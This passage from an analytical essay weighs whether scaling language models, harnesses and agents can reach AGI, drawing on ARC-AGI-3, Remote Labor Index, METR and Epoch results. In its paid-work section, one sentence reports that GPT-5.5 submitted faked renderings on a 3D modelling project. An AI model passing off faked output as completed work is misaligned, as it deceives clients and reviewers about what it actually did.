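On the behavioural definition, a system that needs all this help still understands structure if its answers follow the document's relations. Suppose someone edits the amendment so that it replaces clause 15, and the recursive model changes its answer about the crate for that reason. The model and harness together have then shown some structural understanding, whether the relation is recorded in the network's activity or in a Python variable.

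A stricter standard would disqualify people. Lawyers use tables of contents, search functions and notes, and people don't assume a lawyer misunderstands a contract when she looks up a clause.

But the lawyer decides what to look up. If she gives a clerk the four relevant passages and a rule for combining them, he may get the right answer without knowing how the contract works. Credit for understanding the structure should go mostly to whoever chose how to divide the task. Opus 5.5 should get a good part of the credit when it designs the programs that a smaller model learns to write, but the credit belongs to the model that finds the program through its own trial and error, as in the OOLONG runs.

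Models can also lack the skill to choose how to divide work, in which case advising them to divide it isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues chained four tasks so that each answer unlocked the next. Their trained model solved all four 55 per cent of the time. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered this to 47 per cent, while training on examples of doing so raised it to 78 per cent.

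For many documents, one can choose the right division without first grasping the whole, so the approach is not circular. A law student can learn to look up every defined term, find every later mention of each clause's number, and repeat until nothing new turns up. This general routine works for the pump contract, and anyone could write it before seeing that contract.

A search for "14" or "Delivery Loss" would miss the amendment if it said only that "damage by the Buyer's haulier is no longer an excuse", with no clause number or defined term. A copy of the model that read page 190 with the right question would catch it. Novels are harder still. If a letter in chapter 30 changes what a remark in chapter 2 meant, nothing in chapter 2 marks the remark as important, so the copy taking notes on that chapter may well leave it out. The copy reading chapter 30 would then have no record of the remark.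 A second reading could connect the two, but only if something leads the main model to look for a connection.

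## What document understanding implies for scaling to AGI

Sceptics argue that AGI needs structural understanding of large bodies of information, and that language models will lack that understanding however far developers scale them. If both premises are true, scaling won't produce AGI.

The argument works only if its terms keep the same meaning throughout, and they often don't. The best evidence for the second premise concerns a model on its own, often in a single pass through its layers. The conclusion concerns what AI companies will build, and they are building systems in which the model writes out its reasoning, runs code and hands work to copies of itself. A single pass of a fixed-depth model may be unable to follow a thousand amendments that keep renumbering each other's clauses, but nobody is proposing to build AGI out of single passes. The meaning of "scaling" also shifts between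 bigger pretraining runs and more of everything.

### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, uses the term only for a system that can learn every skill people can learn as efficiently as they do.

Under OpenAI's definition of AGI, the first premise is an empirical claim about jobs. A system that misreads tangled documents could still qualify if such documents mattered to less than half of paid work, but that seems unlikely. Programming, law, accounting and management all involve large amounts of information that nobody organised for a newcomer, and "highly autonomous" presumably rules out relying on a person to point out the relevant amendment.

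Under ARC Prize's definition, the premise is almost automatically true, because people learn to navigate old codebases and long contracts. But the standard is then human performance, and people rely on notes and search functions and still make a fair number of mistakes. Neither definition requires the network to hold the whole structure by itself.

The choice of definition matters because the same model can look close to AGI under one and far from it under the other. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels in ARC Prize's latest test, which measures how fast a player learns unfamiliar games. But it produced acceptable work on only 20.8 per cent of a set of freelance projects. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that the ARC scores do not show whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition, and that OpenAI reported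 no Astra result on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks.

The reverse inference, from document skill to AGI, is even weaker. A model that solved every version of the contract test at two hundred pages would have an ability that AGI needs, but it might still be unable to edit a video or get better at a job over six months. Astra can already reproduce the right passage from a half-million-token chat without error, yet it fails about four in five freelance projects.

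### Paid work

The freelance figure comes from a benchmark that Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the benchmark's 240 projects come from verified freelancers in 23 fields, including 3D modelling, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

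| Date | Best agent | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

On 240 projects, that is a rise from 6 to about 99. Better models account for only part of it. For the July round, the testers added a second agent that played a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the budget for the other models.

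The latest jump seems more likely to come from better training or a better harness than from a larger model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 17.9 per cent for the model's immediate predecessor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic also cut the price by a fifth, which would be a little odd if the new model were much bigger.

The index is indirect evidence about structure. The client's brief, the source files and the finished work do have to agree, and sometimes they don't. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked renderings, which a reviewer could catch only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry. But an agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to structure, such as an ugly logo. A count of the rejected projects whose parts didn't fit together would be more useful here than the total.

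### The same model at 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people. Every game is solvable by people. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses, at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
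|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. In July, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. This was similar to a lawyer reading the pump contract and forgetting each page except for her notes in the margin.

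Neither setting gives the model any information about the games, so 62.7 per cent isn't a limit on what Astra's network can work out. The gap mostly reflects how much a model loses when it has to choose for itself what to write down.

The effort levels support this reading. With the standard harness, going from low to maximum effort raised the score by 45 points. With the reasoning preserved, it made almost no difference, so much of the extra thinking had probably gone into working out again what the model had already known. (With the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps it then did its thinking in the notes, which the harness keeps.)

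The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. OpenAI had already tried the same two settings on GPT-5.6 Sol, and they raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to only 38.3 per cent. Astra's 99.9 per cent is for a different set of games, but a gap this large must be mostly due to the model. Scores with the standard harness have also risen quickly, from 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* to 7.8 for Sol and then 62.7 for Astra.

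One result favours The Next Web's reading. The Strands Agents team, which develops an open-source harness, reports 99.95 per cent with Claude Opus 5, which scores 30.16 on the official leaderboard. A harness set up for this test could contain hints about it, but if this one doesn't, a model some way behind Astra needed only better support to reach that score.

Astra's notes are relevant to understanding documents. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and used it to record where things were, what each control did and which steps remained. This is much closer to a running table of the current state than the crude removal marks researchers found inside CodeLlama. The rules of each game were also new to the model, much like the private conventions of a company's codebase, which models can't cope with according to the forum argument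 about tangled documents. However, the games had far fewer rules than a codebase has conventions.

### What Chollet says now

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests and co-founded ARC Prize, distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system gains skills it wasn't prepared for. Enough training can give a system skill at almost any task, so skill alone is little evidence of intelligence. This is why his tests use unfamiliar puzzles, and why he has been unimpressed by models that do well at things people have written about at length.

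François Chollet is still best known for saying in 2024 that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, partly because language models drew attention away from other research. Afifi-Sabet (2026) quoted the remark in October in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

ARC Prize's account of Astra is a better guide to his current position, although he reviewed it rather than wrote it. The foundation calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". It also admits it was wrong to expect that people would stay ahead in action efficiency even on games that AI could solve. It still doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games are deterministic and closed-ended. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve them with the standard harness, and Astra still falls well short of that.

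That last condition seems debatable. Humans keep their train of thought between moves, so the Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer way to compare models with people. The standard harness is fairer for comparing different companies' models, which is ARC Prize's other reason for keeping it.

### A proof whose parts have to fit

ARC's games are short compared with the longest arguments models now produce. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found with Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186. The best bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240.

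The standard method for such results combines a list of offsets with an analytic argument. The offsets, such as 0, 2 and 6, must be ones that could all give primes when added to the same starting number. (The offsets 0, 2 and 4 don't work, because one of the three numbers is always divisible by 3.) The analytic argument shows that, if the list is long enough, infinitely many starting numbers give at least two primes. The bound is the width of the narrowest list of the required length, which is 246 for 50 offsets, 240 for 49 and 186 for 40. The new proof therefore presumably needs only 40. If an error deep in the analysis meant that it needed 41, the bound would be 188 and the stated theorem would be unproved.

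This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's output is only locally coherent. It also comes close to what Wyeth said would change his mind about written reasoning, depending on how much of the paper was Astra's work. But a proof is in some ways easier to handle than a contract or a company's records. In a proof, unlike in those documents, terms keep their meanings, no later page replaces an earlier one without notice, and mathematicians can check each step, so a system can fail many times before it succeeds.

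### Which kind of scaling

Of the deficits that sceptics point to, failures to find a passage have nearly disappeared in the best models, and failures to follow a chain of links are becoming less common. Models still rarely get every part of a long task right. The ARC results show that some of the difficulty has moved from reading a text to choosing what to keep from it.

It's much harder to say which kind of scaling produced Astra's results. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and outsiders can't rerun the training without one of them. So the results support the weaker claim that more of everything works, but they give little support to the claim that more pretraining is enough.

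For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a small team spend 11 weeks on the company's internal data and interview about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

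If that's right, what sped up was mainly the finding of better methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers must be going. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Suppose capabilities grow at a rate $s + c$, where $s$ comes from better methods and $c$ from more training compute. To double the total while $c$ stays the same, methods have to improve faster by a factor of

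$$\frac{2(s+c)-c}{s} = 2 + \frac{c}{s},$$

which is 3 if the two contributed equally. Researchers also need computation to run experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of each, so tripling it through labour alone takes a ninefold speed-up. Cotra allows for a wide range and for good ideas getting harder to find, and settles on roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

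Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers will also buy them more computation for experiments. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{experiment compute})^{0.45}.$$

Tripling progress by speeding up labour alone requires a 7.4-fold speed-up, but a threefold speed-up is enough if experiment compute also triples. Accounting for the added compute, he estimates that AI contributes less than half of the acceleration. More of the acceleration would then come from scaling, though from scaling the research budget rather than the model.

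The doubling is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, on which models have always looked strongest.

### What the sceptics still have

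Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) describes Astra's shorthand notes as vindication. He has a point, since the shorthand is symbolic and lies outside the network's activity. But a trained language model came up with it without anyone programming it in, which is what believers in scale would have predicted.

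Marcus mainly doubts that models are robust. He expects them to struggle with open-ended tasks and do best where software can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research institute, has since tried models on work that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 65 per cent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including newer ones, met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. Epoch is one small employer, but models can't easily have trained on its tasks.

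In a related argument, Kaj Sotala wrote in a 2025 essay that models that did well on hard problems still made mistakes on simple ones that needed hardly any special knowledge. He took this as a sign that AGI would require qualitative breakthroughs. His examples are from older models, and Studdiford and Lupyan found that people also do badly on some very simple problems. The pattern still matters if it means that models reason well only in the areas where developers have trained them to.

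Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 fit that worry to some extent. The new model raised the score on a robotics simulation from 27.6 to 64.9 per cent, halving the shortfall from 100 per cent. On a test of office work, it raised the score from 61.5 to 66.1 per cent, cutting the shortfall by only about an eighth. A general improvement in reasoning might have spread more evenly. But tests differ in what holds a model back, so uneven gains are weak evidence about training. Publishing Remote Labor Index results by field would be better, because it would show whether the gains come mainly in fields where developers can generate problems with checkable answers.

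The lack of continual learning is probably the sceptics' strongest remaining argument. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so whatever it learns on the job has to fit in the context window or in notes. This is improving. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for anything missing from the notes. Notes work well for facts such as "the amendment replaced clause 14", but less well for the skill that lets an experienced lawyer spot which amendment looks wrong before she can say why.

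This is a serious gap under ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which is entirely about acquiring skills. Under OpenAI's definition, it matters only to the extent that jobs require the missing ability. One could test this by having a model and a new employee work on the same unfamiliar codebase for six months and comparing how much each improves. If the model, using its notes, improved as much as the employee, this objection would be much weaker.

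### "Scaling won't get there" and "AGI is far off"

People in this debate often cite expert surveys as evidence that AGI is a long way off. The survey they usually cite is from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose panel on the future of AI research reported in March 2025. According to Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, 76 per cent of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

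That is a large majority, but the respondents answered before the best agents could complete even 3 per cent of the freelance projects, and well before Astra. Their answers also depended on what each of them counted as a current approach. Someone who was thinking of pretraining could have said "very unlikely" and not be surprised by what reinforcement learning and harnesses have done since.

More importantly, the question was about method, not dates. In a separate survey from late 2023, 2,778 researchers gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, provided that science continued without major disruption. Many researchers evidently expected something like AGI within a few decades without expecting scale alone to produce it.

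Someone might think that scaling would lead to AGI but that AGI could still be far off, because chips, electricity or money will run short first. Someone else might think that scaling will stall without a new idea, perhaps about continual learning, and still expect AGI soon, because AI is now helping to look for ideas. METR's findings make the second position more plausible than it was in 2025. Alexander argued that laboratories would turn to new methods once scaling stalled, and their researchers would now be working much faster when they started that search.

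Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have also changed a lot, while the argument about method has stayed much the same. Two of these changes had nothing to do with whether a language model can understand a document such as a contract. Voss reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January 2026 because progress had been slower than he expected. In November, Cotra took METR's findings to suggest, at least naively, much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the *AI 2027* team, had projected.
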